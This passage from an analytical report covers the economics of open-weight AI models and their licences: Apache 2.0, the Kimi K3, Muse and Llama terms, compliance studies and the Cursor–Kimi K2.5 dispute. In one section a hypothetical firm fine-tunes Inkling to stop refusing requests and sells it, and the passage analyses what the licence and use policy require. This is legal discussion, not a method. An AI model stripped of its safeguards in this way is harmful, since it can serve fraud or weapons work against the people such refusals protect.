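Jamison and Yu also estimated their own economic model, using data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six features, including its weights, licence and training data, and counted how many outside developers built on it each month. They assumed that each company chooses the degree of openness that earns it the most. At that point, the cost of opening slightly further equals the benefit now plus the benefit later.

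The immediate benefit covered less than half of the cost, and only Alibaba's was clearly above zero. Future benefits covered the rest, because companies learn from what outsiders do with their models. Having a hundred extra outside developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's quality, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average model scored about 0.25.

Openness also attracted fewer extra developers to stronger models. The estimated effect falls to zero at a quality score of about 0.43 and is negative above that. The best model in the sample scored 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models are too large for most people to run themselves, so the freedom to do so is worth less. If they are right, models with a trillion parameters should benefit least from this kind of adoption.

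The division between present and future benefits is unreliable, though. Nobody observes the cost of openness directly, so Jamison and Yu inferred it from the same choices they wanted to explain. They assumed an immediate benefit of 2.5 per adopter, but their final estimate was 0.03. They tried repeating the calculation until the two values agreed, but it was numerically unstable. The method also assumes companies maximise profit. If a company opened its models on principle, or for fame, that motive would appear in the model as expected future profit. The model supports the claim that outside developers help a company improve, but it can't show that companies open models for that reason.

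#### Openness as outsourcing

*Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) uses the theory of global value chains, which studies how companies divide production among themselves, rather than a mathematical model. Companies usually outsource low-value work and keep what they do best, but AI companies are giving away something that took huge investment to build. Foster explains this as "strategic market openness", in which a company uses free models to help create markets and influence them through data, infrastructure, technical standards and national policy, while keeping scarce inputs such as computing power and training data for itself. The recipients can still gain, because contractors have sometimes come to profit from work that large companies outsourced as unprofitable.

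The idea is hard to test because it is broad enough to fit almost any release. Foster's list of nine prominent models released up to August 2025 is more informative. Six were their developer's leading model, and the other three, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, were small or old versions.

### Usage and revenue

Most data on who pays for which model come from OpenRouter, a site that handles a little under 1% of the market for paid access to language models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) collected its daily prices and token counts from May to September 2025. Open models accounted for about 21% of the tokens but 4% of the revenue. Weighted by use, they cost about a sixth as much as closed models and scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions.

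Competition among hosts explains part of the price difference. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

It is harder to explain why so few buyers chose the cheaper models. Buyers used open models 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and test scores. Nagle and Yue estimate that buyers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was cheaper and scored better on tests. They extrapolated from a very small part of the market and treated test scores as a complete measure of quality. They interpret the $24.8 billion as the value buyers place on things the tests leave out, such as a trusted brand or not having to switch.

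The data also leave out anyone who runs a model on their own machines, which would understate the use of open models. However, Nagle told MIT Sloan that OpenRouter attracts people who are more willing than most to use open models, which would overstate it.

Revenue figures from OpenRouter help explain why a smaller developer might give its models away. In one week of September 2025, Anthropic's models brought in $2.7 million on the platform, while DeepSeek's brought in $76,000, which DeepSeek had to share with other hosts. A company in DeepSeek's position loses little by letting others serve its models, unless it could have charged Anthropic's prices by staying closed. Whether release pays depends on how much the company would have earned that way, which no dataset records.

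The revenue gap persisted into 2026. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that in June, open models accounted for 29% of the tokens passing through Vercel, a web-hosting company that also connects customers to AI models, but less than 4% of the spending. Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, so its customers paid at least thirteen times as much per token as users of open models. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) quotes a Mozilla report that gives open models 20% of use and 4% of revenue. Those figures nearly match Nagle and Yue's, so they may come from the same 2025 data rather than a new measurement.

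RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open models rose from 4.5% of business token use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Vercel's figure of 29% for all open models, even allowing for the platforms' different customers. Use of open models is probably growing, but there is little sign yet that their revenue is growing too.

### Prices

Open models may not stay much cheaper than closed ones. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that open models cost 90% less than closed models of the same measured ability. K3's 2.8 trillion parameters are free to download, but the model is still expensive to use, and its price is much closer to its rivals'. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, while in September 2026 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $12 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra, according to *On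 the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026).

The complements argument also depends on people using more AI when it gets cheaper, and estimates of how much more vary widely. Demirer and colleagues put the price elasticity slightly above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by a little over 10%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, puts the increase at only 0.5% to 0.7%. If prices halved, use would roughly double on the first estimate but rise by only about 4% on the second, in which case Nvidia would gain almost nothing.

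The higher estimate is more relevant here, though Demirer and colleagues call it preliminary. *State of AI* compares different models, and good models tend to be expensive and popular, which hides the effect of price. With an elasticity near one, total spending on models hardly changes when prices fall, but people use far more computing. This helps a company that sells chips, at least if prices fall because model sellers accept thinner margins and not because models need fewer chips. It doesn't help a company that depends on those margins.

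### Downloads

Downloads are a poor guide to the use of the largest models, because a host can download K3 once and serve thousands of customers, while software may automatically download a tiny model repeatedly. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of Hugging Face downloads, and no model from 2026 is in the top 25.

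Download counts are more useful for following trends among the leading developers. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, found a similar shift towards China in download records supplied by Hugging Face. The Chinese competition that some American companies cite as a reason to release models is therefore real, though they may have other reasons too.

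Alibaba's hope of making Qwen a standard also has some support. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen. The count doesn't show how many of the makers of these models rent servers from Alibaba.

### Does a company's business predict its position?

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. A July 2026 industry letter supporting open-weight models offers a rough test. As the theory predicts, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed it and Anthropic did not. But OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, joined within days.

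Google isn't much of an exception, because it has advertising and cloud businesses and already gives away its smaller Gemma models. OpenAI is harder to explain, because its business closely resembles Anthropic's and yet it took the opposite position. Signing may have required little sacrifice, since a company can support open models in general and keep its own best ones closed. Anthropic could have signed with as little sacrifice, so something besides revenue must separate the two. Anthropic says its reason is safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that nobody can recall or update weights after release.

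Releases are better evidence than signatures because a company gives something up by releasing a model, and the main exceptions on releases are Moonshot and DeepSeek. RedMonk points to venture capital and Chinese state support, including an $8 billion national AI fund, which let companies put off worrying about profit. Chinese developers usually publish weights 10 to 14 days after launching a model, while American ones often take a hundred days or more. By publishing sooner, Chinese companies give up more of the period when exclusive access is worth most, so they seem either to value that income less or to expect less of it.

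One weakness of the theory is that almost every technology company sells something that complements AI, so it is easy to cite a complement when a company releases a model and ignore it when a company doesn't. Comparisons within a single company are less vulnerable to this problem. Meta turned away from opening its best models once it sold access to them. In 2026, according to RedMonk, Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version, which few customers can run themselves and which other cloud companies would most like to sell.

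## What the Apache 2.0 licence permits

Many companies that put no commercial limits on their weights use Apache 2.0, a 2004 licence written for software. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found Apache 2.0 on 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026, and the similar MIT licence on another 63. Thinking Machines Lab chose Apache 2.0 for Inkling, so anyone may copy, change and sell that model without paying, as long as they pass on a few notices.

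### The licence clause by clause

The licence has nine sections, the first of which defines terms. SPDX's public catalogue of software licences reproduces the full text in its entry *Apache License 2.0* (2004).

Section 2 grants everyone a copyright licence to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works, display and perform it in public, sublicense it and distribute it. The grant is worldwide, free of charge, "perpetual" and "irrevocable". A developer that regrets a release can take the files down and release its next version under other terms, but it can't withdraw the permission it has already given.

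A patent can cover a method, so a user with permission to copy a model might still infringe a patent by running it. Under Section 3, each contributor therefore licenses any of its patents that its own contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the rest of the work. If a user sues anyone on the ground that the work infringes a patent, the user's patent licences for that work terminate on the day of filing. For example, if a chip company brought such a suit against Thinking Machines Lab over the way Inkling routes tokens to experts, it would lose its licence to any Thinking Machines patents that Inkling uses, but it would keep its copyright licence. Suing through a subsidiary wouldn't preserve the patent licence, because the Apache licence treats companies under common control as one.

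Section 4 sets the conditions for passing on copies, changed or unchanged. The distributor must

- give recipients a copy of the licence;
- put prominent notices on modified files stating that it changed them;
- keep the copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices from the source form of the work;
- pass on the attribution notices in the NOTICE file, if the work came with one.

The licence's conditions on distribution do not apply to someone who only runs the model, or sells access to it from their own servers, because they do not give anyone a copy. A distributor that meets the conditions may apply different terms to its own changes, or to the modified version as a whole. It can therefore build a closed commercial product on an Apache-licensed model.

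Under section 5, the same licence covers improvements that someone submits to the developer unless the sender states otherwise, but nobody has to submit any. Section 6 gives no permission to use the developer's trademarks, except for customary use in describing where the work came from.

Under sections 7 and 8, the developer supplies the work "as is", without promising that it functions or that it doesn't infringe other people's rights. The developer accepts no liability for damages unless the law requires it to (for gross negligence, for example) or it has agreed to in writing. Section 9 lets distributors sell their own support or warranties, but only if they protect the original contributors from any resulting claims. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Who's liable if your AI model generates infringing content*, many providers of closed models instead promise to cover customers if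 a copyright owner sues them over the model's output. These providers usually require the customer to keep the built-in filters on.

The MIT licence does much the same in about 170 words. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell the software, provided copies include the copyright notice and the licence, and it disclaims warranty and liability. It doesn't mention patents or trademarks, doesn't require notices of changes and isn't expressly irrevocable. Apache 2.0 is safer for a company worried about patents, because an MIT user has to argue that permission to use the software implies a patent licence.

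### What it leaves out

Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what a model can be used for. It doesn't require users to keep a model's safeguards, install updates, report incidents or tell the developer that they have a copy. It doesn't let the developer recall a model, and its only termination clause applies to patent licences.

Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache 2.0 does not allow limits on use, because section 2 grants such broad rights and section 4 lists all the conditions. They also cite section 9 as making acceptance of the licence unnecessary. This is a mistake, since that section is about warranties, but it does not affect their conclusion. The lack of limits is deliberate. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that approves open-source licences, does not approve any that discriminate between fields of use, so a version of Apache 2.0 that banned weapons work would lose its approval.

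An irrevocable licence can conflict with other laws. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, describe a California statute that requires some AI developers to build hidden labels into generated content. If a developer learns that a licensee has disabled the labelling, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, but a developer that used Apache 2.0 would have promised never to revoke it. The labels apply to images, video and audio. The rule therefore probably doesn't affect Inkling, which produces only text, but it would matter for an open image generator.

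### Inkling's mirror and its use policy

The redistribution conditions involve little work, as an independent mirror of Inkling run by a Hugging Face user called xlr8harder shows. The operator added a LICENSE file because the original repository had no separate one. The mirror's description states that the operator changed the README and the metadata, and that the model files otherwise match a specific version of the original. Any notices embedded in those files are still there, and there was no NOTICE file to pass on. The description uses the names "Inkling" and "Thinking Machines Lab" only to identify the model and disclaims any connection with the company. This took a few paragraphs of text and seems to satisfy sections 4 and 6.

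The operator also declined to pass on the *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which Thinking Machines Lab publishes separately to limit how Inkling is used. According to the policy, anyone who accesses, downloads or uses the weights, or any modified version of them, agrees to its terms. The terms prohibit help with mass-casualty weapons, malicious code and scams, as well as unlicensed medical advice and automated decisions that affect a person's rights. The company may change the policy at any time and treats continued use as acceptance.

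This is hard to reconcile with a perpetual licence for any purpose. Within days of the release, a user called Araki raised the problem on Inkling's discussion page and suggested that the company either mention the extra terms in a NOTICE file or stop using the Apache label. A NOTICE file would have made the policy easier to find but not binding, because under section 4 such files do not modify the licence.

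The policy could still bind people as a separate contract. Henderson and Lemley explain that most US courts enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them, which is easy to give. Meta gives it by making people click to accept its terms before they download Llama from the official repository. Courts are much less likely to enforce terms that a user could find only by following a link. Courts in some parts of the country also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying material copyright doesn't protect.

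Even a valid contract binds only the parties to it, and someone who downloads Inkling from the mirror has had no dealings with Thinking Machines Lab. The mirror's operator also says that the policy is not a condition of using the files. NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling* (2026) adds a third arrangement by putting use of the model under Nvidia's own agreement, listing Apache 2.0 as "additional information" and linking to the policy as a reference. The terms therefore depend on where a user gets the model.

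### Selling an Inkling that no longer refuses

Suppose a firm downloads Inkling, fine-tunes it on its own records, trains it to stop refusing requests, and sells the result. The table separates the firm's duties under the licence from those that come from other sources.

| Step | What Apache 2.0 requires | Duties from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Download and run the model | Nothing | Sanctions and export-control law |
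| Fine-tune it on the firm's records | Nothing | Privacy law; copyright and contracts covering the records |
| Remove its refusals | Nothing | Usually none; possibly the use policy |
| Sell access from the firm's servers | Nothing, apart from respecting the trademarks | Consumer protection, civil liability and criminal law |
| Sell copies of the weights | Licence copy, notices on changed files, retained notices, no use of the trademarks as a brand | The same, plus export-control law again |

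The licence requires a firm that distributes a modified model to state that it changed the files, but not what it changed. A buyer could therefore receive a properly labelled copy without knowing that the model's refusals had been removed. If the firm hid this from a customer who was relying on those refusals, the customer's remedy would come from the law on misleading sales.

If the use policy binds the firm, the firm would also have to tell end users about known material risks and answer for its customers' compliance. It is unclear whether the firm could remove the refusals at all. The policy forbids users to "circumvent, disable, or remove measures" in the model "to engage in conduct or generate or manipulate content prohibited by this Model AUP". The natural reading is that removal is forbidden only when it serves a prohibited purpose, so a firm that sells the model to security researchers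 for lawful testing could argue that it complies. On a stricter reading, removing refusals is a breach whatever the reason.

If a customer uses the model to defraud someone, the disclaimers in sections 7 and 8 help protect Thinking Machines Lab against claims by the firm, which took the model on those terms. They don't bind the victim, who never accepted the licence. The victim, or a public authority, would rely on ordinary law, and would more likely pursue the fraudster or the firm than the original developer. Henderson and Lemley report a loosely similar case from 2024, in which the San Francisco City Attorney sued companies that had modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The developers' licences prohibited such uses, but no developer had gone to court over them.

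### Does copyright protect weights?

Apache 2.0 licenses a "work of authorship", and model weights may not be one. Henderson and Lemley think US copyright law probably doesn't protect weights. The law requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office looks for a person who had "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its elements. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The Office compares prompting an AI to instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training too. US law also excludes methods and processes from copyright, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

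There are several arguments on the other side:

- **Compiled software.** Copyright covers the ones and zeros of a compiled program, although people can't read them. Henderson and Lemley reply that a programmer wrote the code behind those digits, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form.
- **Selection of data.** A creative selection of material can have its own copyright, and weights could count as an encoding of the training set. But a developer that gathers most of the public internet has made little creative selection, and weights don't much resemble the data.
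- **Stored works.** A developer could train a model to memorise text that the developer owns, then claim copyright in the copy inside. This would be an awkward argument for AI companies, which tell courts that their models don't store other people's books.
- **The accompanying software.** Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but users can choose other code. Thinking Machines Lab itself lists five different frameworks for running Inkling.

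In *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024) treat training as a way of compressing data, which would make weights a copy or derivative of the training works. They argue that the EU's database right, which protects investment rather than creativity, could then cover both the original weights and fine-tuned versions. If so, Apache 2.0 might not clearly permit use of the weights in Europe, because it grants copyright and patent permissions but doesn't mention database rights. A European user would have to argue, probably successfully, that a developer who publishes weights under the licence must have meant to permit their use.

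The compression theory also strengthens claims against developers by the people whose works they trained on. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the US Copyright Act doesn't settle whether weights are a copy of those works. Weights might count as a copy if someone can reliably reproduce a work from them, even though the stored numbers look nothing like it. If a novelist won such a case over an Apache-licensed model, the licence wouldn't protect people who had downloaded it, because section 7 disclaims any promise of non-infringement.

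A Chinese court has protected a model without relying on copyright. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) describes how Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, accused a rival of copying the structure and parameters of a model that turns selfies into cartoon characters. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court held that copyright law did not protect the structure and parameters, but that the rival had competed unfairly by taking the product of Douyin's investment. Douyin had not offered its model to the public, so the ruling is little threat to someone who follows an open licence.

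Whether copyright protects the weights matters little to users of Inkling, because the licence gives them permission if they need it. If it doesn't, Thinking Machines Lab could lose the ability to enforce the notice conditions. The question matters much more for developers whose licences contain commercial or use limits, because they have more to enforce.

### Source, outputs and distilled models

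Apache 2.0 defines "source" form as the preferred form for making modifications, and "object" form as what results from mechanically transforming the source. The difference is clear for a program, because programmers edit readable code and a compiler translates it. A model's weights could plausibly count as either. People who adapt models nearly always start from the weights, which suggests that the weights are the source, but the developer made them by running training code on data, which makes them look more like a compiled program.

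Apache 2.0 can be applied to model weights without settling whether they are source or object form, because the licence permits distribution in either form and never requires anyone to supply source. Thinking Machines Lab can therefore keep its data and training code private. However, distributors must keep old notices only in the source form of derivative works, so this condition might not apply to weights if they are object form.

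It is similarly unclear whether fine-tuned models are derivative works. The licence counts something as a derivative work only if the changes amount to an original work of authorship, and automated training may not meet that test. The law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that the concept developed around creative works and that its application to trained models depends on the facts. This probably makes little difference for a fine-tuned Inkling, because it still contains most of the original and section 4 covers copies of the work "with or without modifications".

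It is harder to say how the licence applies to a model's outputs, because it doesn't mention them. Franceschelli and colleagues would treat an output as a derivative work of the model's weights, so a distributor might have to attach the Apache licence to text that Inkling generated, which nobody does. If neither weights nor outputs have copyright, as in Henderson and Lemley's view, the licence has nothing to apply to.

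A developer can distil a model without copying its weights, so the new model may not count as a derivative work. Apache 2.0 permits derivative works anyway, so developers may distil Inkling in either case. The only open question is whether they must include the licence and notices with the new model. They probably do not have to, but Chae and colleagues consider the matter unclear enough to propose a revised licence that expressly covers outputs and distillation.

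### Why Apache-licensed weights are not enough for open-source AI

The Open Source Initiative published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. Besides the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, it requires the developer to provide

- the parameters, including the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed the data;
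- information about the training data that would let a skilled person build a substantially equivalent system.

The same requirements apply to anything described as "open source weights". A developer can't avoid them by claiming the label only for the weights.

Inkling meets the first requirement but not the other two. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* discloses that the company began collecting data for model development in 2025 and that its processing "may include deduplication and filtering", which is far too little information to rebuild the model. If the use policy is binding, Inkling also doesn't give users the freedom to use it for any purpose. The definition applies whether or not copyright protects weights. Even if weights are "free by their nature", the developer must state explicitly that everyone can use them.

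Volunteers for the Open Source Initiative tested its definition of open-source AI on existing models, and the initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the results. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Three of the four that failed had weights under open-source licences, Apache 2.0 for Grok and Mixtral and MIT for Phi-2. The initiative doesn't regard these results as certifications, and it reviews licences, not individual models.

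Some critics find the Open Source AI Definition too lax because it lets developers withhold data that they can't legally share. In The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition What the Critics Say* (2024), Julien Sobrier of the security company Endor Labs said that the whole chain should be available, including the training set. The Free Software Foundation, quoted in OSPO Alliance (2025), takes a similar position on applications that depend on private medical data. It would call such an application nonfree, though it accepts that using it could be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy is less certain, and expects a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

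The initiative replies that hospitals can't publish patient records, so a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Developers must share the data they are free to share, list what others can find or buy, and describe the rest in detail. The initiative also argues that data is not the equivalent of source code, partly because its volunteers judged training code more important than data for modifying a system.

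Others find the definition too strict. According to the OSPO Alliance slides, people have made thousands of derivatives of Llama without its training code, and none of the leading commercial releases meet the definition. The initiative answers that outsiders should be able to rework a system as fully as its original developers can, which fine-tuning doesn't allow.

Each group of critics has a good case about a different freedom. The Llama derivatives are strong evidence that weights are enough for many kinds of modification, but they don't show that weights are enough for study. A researcher who wants to know whether Inkling trained on the questions in a benchmark, or on papers about dangerous viruses, needs to see the data or at least a full list of what it contains. The volunteers' judgement that training code matters more was also about modification, so it doesn't answer the critics who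 want the data for study.

TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that in June 2026 the G7 digital ministers called for shared terms to describe openness and rejected a simple division into open and closed. A few days earlier, the Linux Foundation had released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence framework for AI models. Better licences may settle database rights or what users can do with outputs, but they can't give users access to training data that a developer has decided to withhold.

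## Custom licences, compliance and the EU exemption

Apache 2.0 gives a developer no share of what other companies earn by selling its model. Moonshot and Meta wrote their own licences for their largest open-weight models. Both licences require big hosting businesses to negotiate, while most other users pay nothing. This is a commercial limit, which determines who must pay or ask permission. A use limit bans a purpose, such as military work, for every user. Moonshot and Meta now have very similar commercial limits, but only Meta sets use limits.

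### The Kimi K3 License

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 begins much like the MIT licence. Anyone may use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model without paying a licence fee, provided they keep the copyright and permission notices. The terms cover Moonshot's code as well as the weights. Two further conditions apply to larger businesses.

The first concerns "Model as a Service", which the licence defines as giving outsiders access to a language model in a way that lets them control its inputs, parameters or training data. A company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose if it or any of its affiliates runs such a business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any 12 consecutive months.

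The $20 million threshold applies to total revenue, so a host that earns $30 million a year needs an agreement even if only $1 million of that comes from K3. A host also needs an agreement for other commercial uses of K3. A cloud provider that already sells access to other models would need one to build K3 into a translation app for its customers, whereas a much larger retailer that hosts no models could put K3 in its shopping app without one. The blog Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

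The second condition requires a product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". The hosting condition also uses a $20 million figure, but over twelve months instead of one, so the revenue threshold here is much higher.

Neither condition applies to internal use, as long as the model and its outputs stay inside the company. Customers who use K3 through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner" are also exempt. The maker of a very popular app can therefore avoid displaying the name by buying from a certified host, which gives hosts another reason to make a deal with Moonshot.

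The hosting condition seems to be working. Outlook Business says Moonshot has reportedly signed revenue-sharing agreements with smaller cloud platforms, and the Chinese IT company Chinasoft International confirmed having one in July. It also cites analysts who expect few users to run K3 themselves because of the computing cost. If they are right, the hosting condition covers most of K3's commercial use.

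The licence doesn't list any banned uses. It says only that use of the model must comply with the law.

Moonshot asked for much less a year earlier. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with one added sentence requiring large products to display the model's name. A host of any size could sell access to K2 and owe Moonshot nothing. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of licence texts, has an entry for this version of the licence. Willison noted that K2.5 had the same terms. With K3, Moonshot added the hosting condition and stopped calling the licence a modified MIT licence. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently describing K3 as "open weight" rather than "open source".

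### Meta's terms, from Llama to Muse

Meta's Llama licences limited commercial use by very large companies. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, a company needed Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users on the day Meta released the model. Only a few of the world's largest technology companies were that big, and a start-up that passed 700 million users later did not need permission.

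The Llama licences also set many limits on use. The Llama 3.2 licence incorporates Meta's acceptable use policy by reference, so breaking the policy breaks the licence. This binds users more firmly than Inkling's use policy, which is separate from its Apache licence. Llama's policy bans military work, illegal weapons, the operation of critical infrastructure, fraud and many other activities. Llama 4 had a similar policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB lists as *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy 2025*.

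Both policies also withheld rights to the multimodal models from individuals living in the European Union and companies with their principal place of business there. Llama 3.2 included text-only models that these developers could still use, but every Llama 4 model accepts images, so the exclusion covered the whole family. It didn't apply to end users, so people in the EU could still use apps that companies based elsewhere built on the models. Meta had announced in July 2024 that it would keep its multimodal models out of the EU, and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

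In August 2026 Meta dropped all such terms for Muse Glimmer, which it released under Apache 2.0. Two months later it released Muse Spark Open under a new Muse Model License. Meta describes the terms as "limited" and says they let "many developers" use the model for free. According to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), developers pay nothing to adapt the model or include it in their own software, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue has passed $20 million over 12 months. The licence also requires products built on the model to carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open" and prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

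The sizes of the two models probably explain the difference in commercial terms. Muse Glimmer runs on a single graphics card, so hosts have little to sell. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, and most people who want it will have to pay a host. Only the larger model has use limits, so a defence contractor may build on Glimmer but not on Muse Spark Open. This difference is harder to explain. Meta may consider the larger model more dangerous because it is more capable, or it may want to avoid blame if a more widely used model fails in a power station.

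### Mistral's change of licence

Mistral moved in the same direction as Moonshot, releasing Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025 and Large 4 under a custom licence ten months later. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that the company extends its argument for independence to security teams, saying they should not have to depend on a closed provider's changing rules about which requests to refuse.

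Large 4's licence determines whether a large customer can run the model itself for free, and Mistral has set strict commercial limits before. An earlier licence, for a different model, gives no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. Such a company can't run the model or anyone's modified version of it, even internally, without buying a commercial licence, which Mistral may refuse to sell. Large 4's terms may differ from these and from Large 3's Apache terms.

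The table compares the custom licences on the Kimi, Muse and Llama models.

| Licence | Who needs a separate agreement | Who must display the name | Banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2 and K2.5) | Nobody | Products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue | None listed |
| Kimi K3 License | Companies that host language models and have over $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Same as K2, with exemptions | None listed, but use must be lawful |
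| Muse Model License | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have over $20 million in revenue over 12 months | All products built on the model | Military, critical infrastructure |
| Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 licences | Companies with over 700 million monthly users at the model's release | All products built on the model | A long list, including military uses, weapons and fraud |

### How often people follow the terms

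Several studies have compared the licences on models with those on what people build from them. The largest, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), covered 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. When developers used a model in an application, they dropped restrictive terms in 35.5% of cases by giving the application a permissive licence.

That figure probably overstates the number of breaches. A programmer can put an application's own code under the MIT licence and have the application download Llama from Meta, and Llama then keeps its own licence. The programmer breaches that licence only by distributing the model without its terms or by ignoring another condition. The figure is better evidence that users often can't learn from an application's licence which restrictions apply to the model inside.

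Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* and found a similar drift among fine-tuned models, which tended to have more permissive licences than their parent models, often in violation of the parent's terms. This is stronger evidence of non-compliance, because a fine-tuned model usually contains most of its parent, so uploading it distributes a copy.

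Many developers ignore even the simplest licence conditions. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026), Jewitt and colleagues checked 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications to see whether those with permissive licences included the text and notices that such licences require. The full licence text was missing from 95.8% of the models, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Of the applications that used models with the proper notices, only 5.75% passed them on.

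Most of these omissions do little harm. Thinking Machines Lab's repository for Inkling had no separate licence file, but the company clearly meant to use Apache 2.0. Careless labelling matters more when a custom licence limits commercial use. Nvidia's page for Kimi K3 places the model under Nvidia's own agreement and lists "Modified MIT License" as additional information. That was the licence for K2, so a host that relied on the label would not know that it might need an agreement with Moonshot.

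These studies can only examine what people publish, so they can't detect a company that runs a modified model on its own servers under another name. The best-known licence dispute of 2026 began this way.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Its announcement didn't mention any outside model, but within a day a developer found an identifier referring to Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's network traffic.

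People quickly pointed to the display clause in K2.5's licence, and one commenter on the forum Hacker News called the case "pretty clear-cut". Cursor did not display "Kimi K2.5" in its editor, and its reported revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, over eight times the clause's threshold.

Cursor then confirmed that it had started from K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said that the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. A Cursor co-founder said that not mentioning Kimi in the announcement was a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had used K2.5 through the host Fireworks AI, as part of an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor kept building on K2.5, which Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes as the base of Composer 2.5, released in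 May.

It is therefore unclear whether Cursor broke the licence. If Cursor got its rights to the model through the partnership, the partnership's terms could have replaced the display clause, but neither company has published them. The commenters read the public licence correctly but couldn't know whether it was the only agreement. A similar case would be easier to decide under K3's licence, because it exempts customers of certified inference partners.

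Moonshot had good reasons not to pursue the matter. Cursor's success was good publicity for K2.5, and a lawsuit would have tested whether a developer can enforce a licence on weights at all. The discovery also depended on luck, since Cursor could easily have changed the identifier before anyone noticed it.

### Enforcing a licence

If copyright protects weights, a developer can sue anyone who copies them in breach of its licence. If it doesn't, the developer can sue only people who agreed to its terms, and usually has to prove its losses from the breach.

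Commercial limits are enforceable in practice even if their legal basis is uncertain. A host has to advertise a model to sell it, so Moonshot can find the hosts that offer K3 by searching online. Moonshot's loss is the share of revenue that the host should have paid, which is fairly easy to calculate. A host also has reason to stay on good terms with Moonshot, which may offer it early access to the next model or help with running the current one. Finally, a host may prefer paying a modest share of its revenue to becoming the test case on whether copyright covers model weights.

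Use limits have none of these advantages. People who build weapons or run scams don't advertise which model they use, and they can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't see them. Even if the developer finds them, it may not have lost any money. In the San Francisco case that Henderson and Lemley describe, the city sued the companies making sexual images, but no model developer had sued them.

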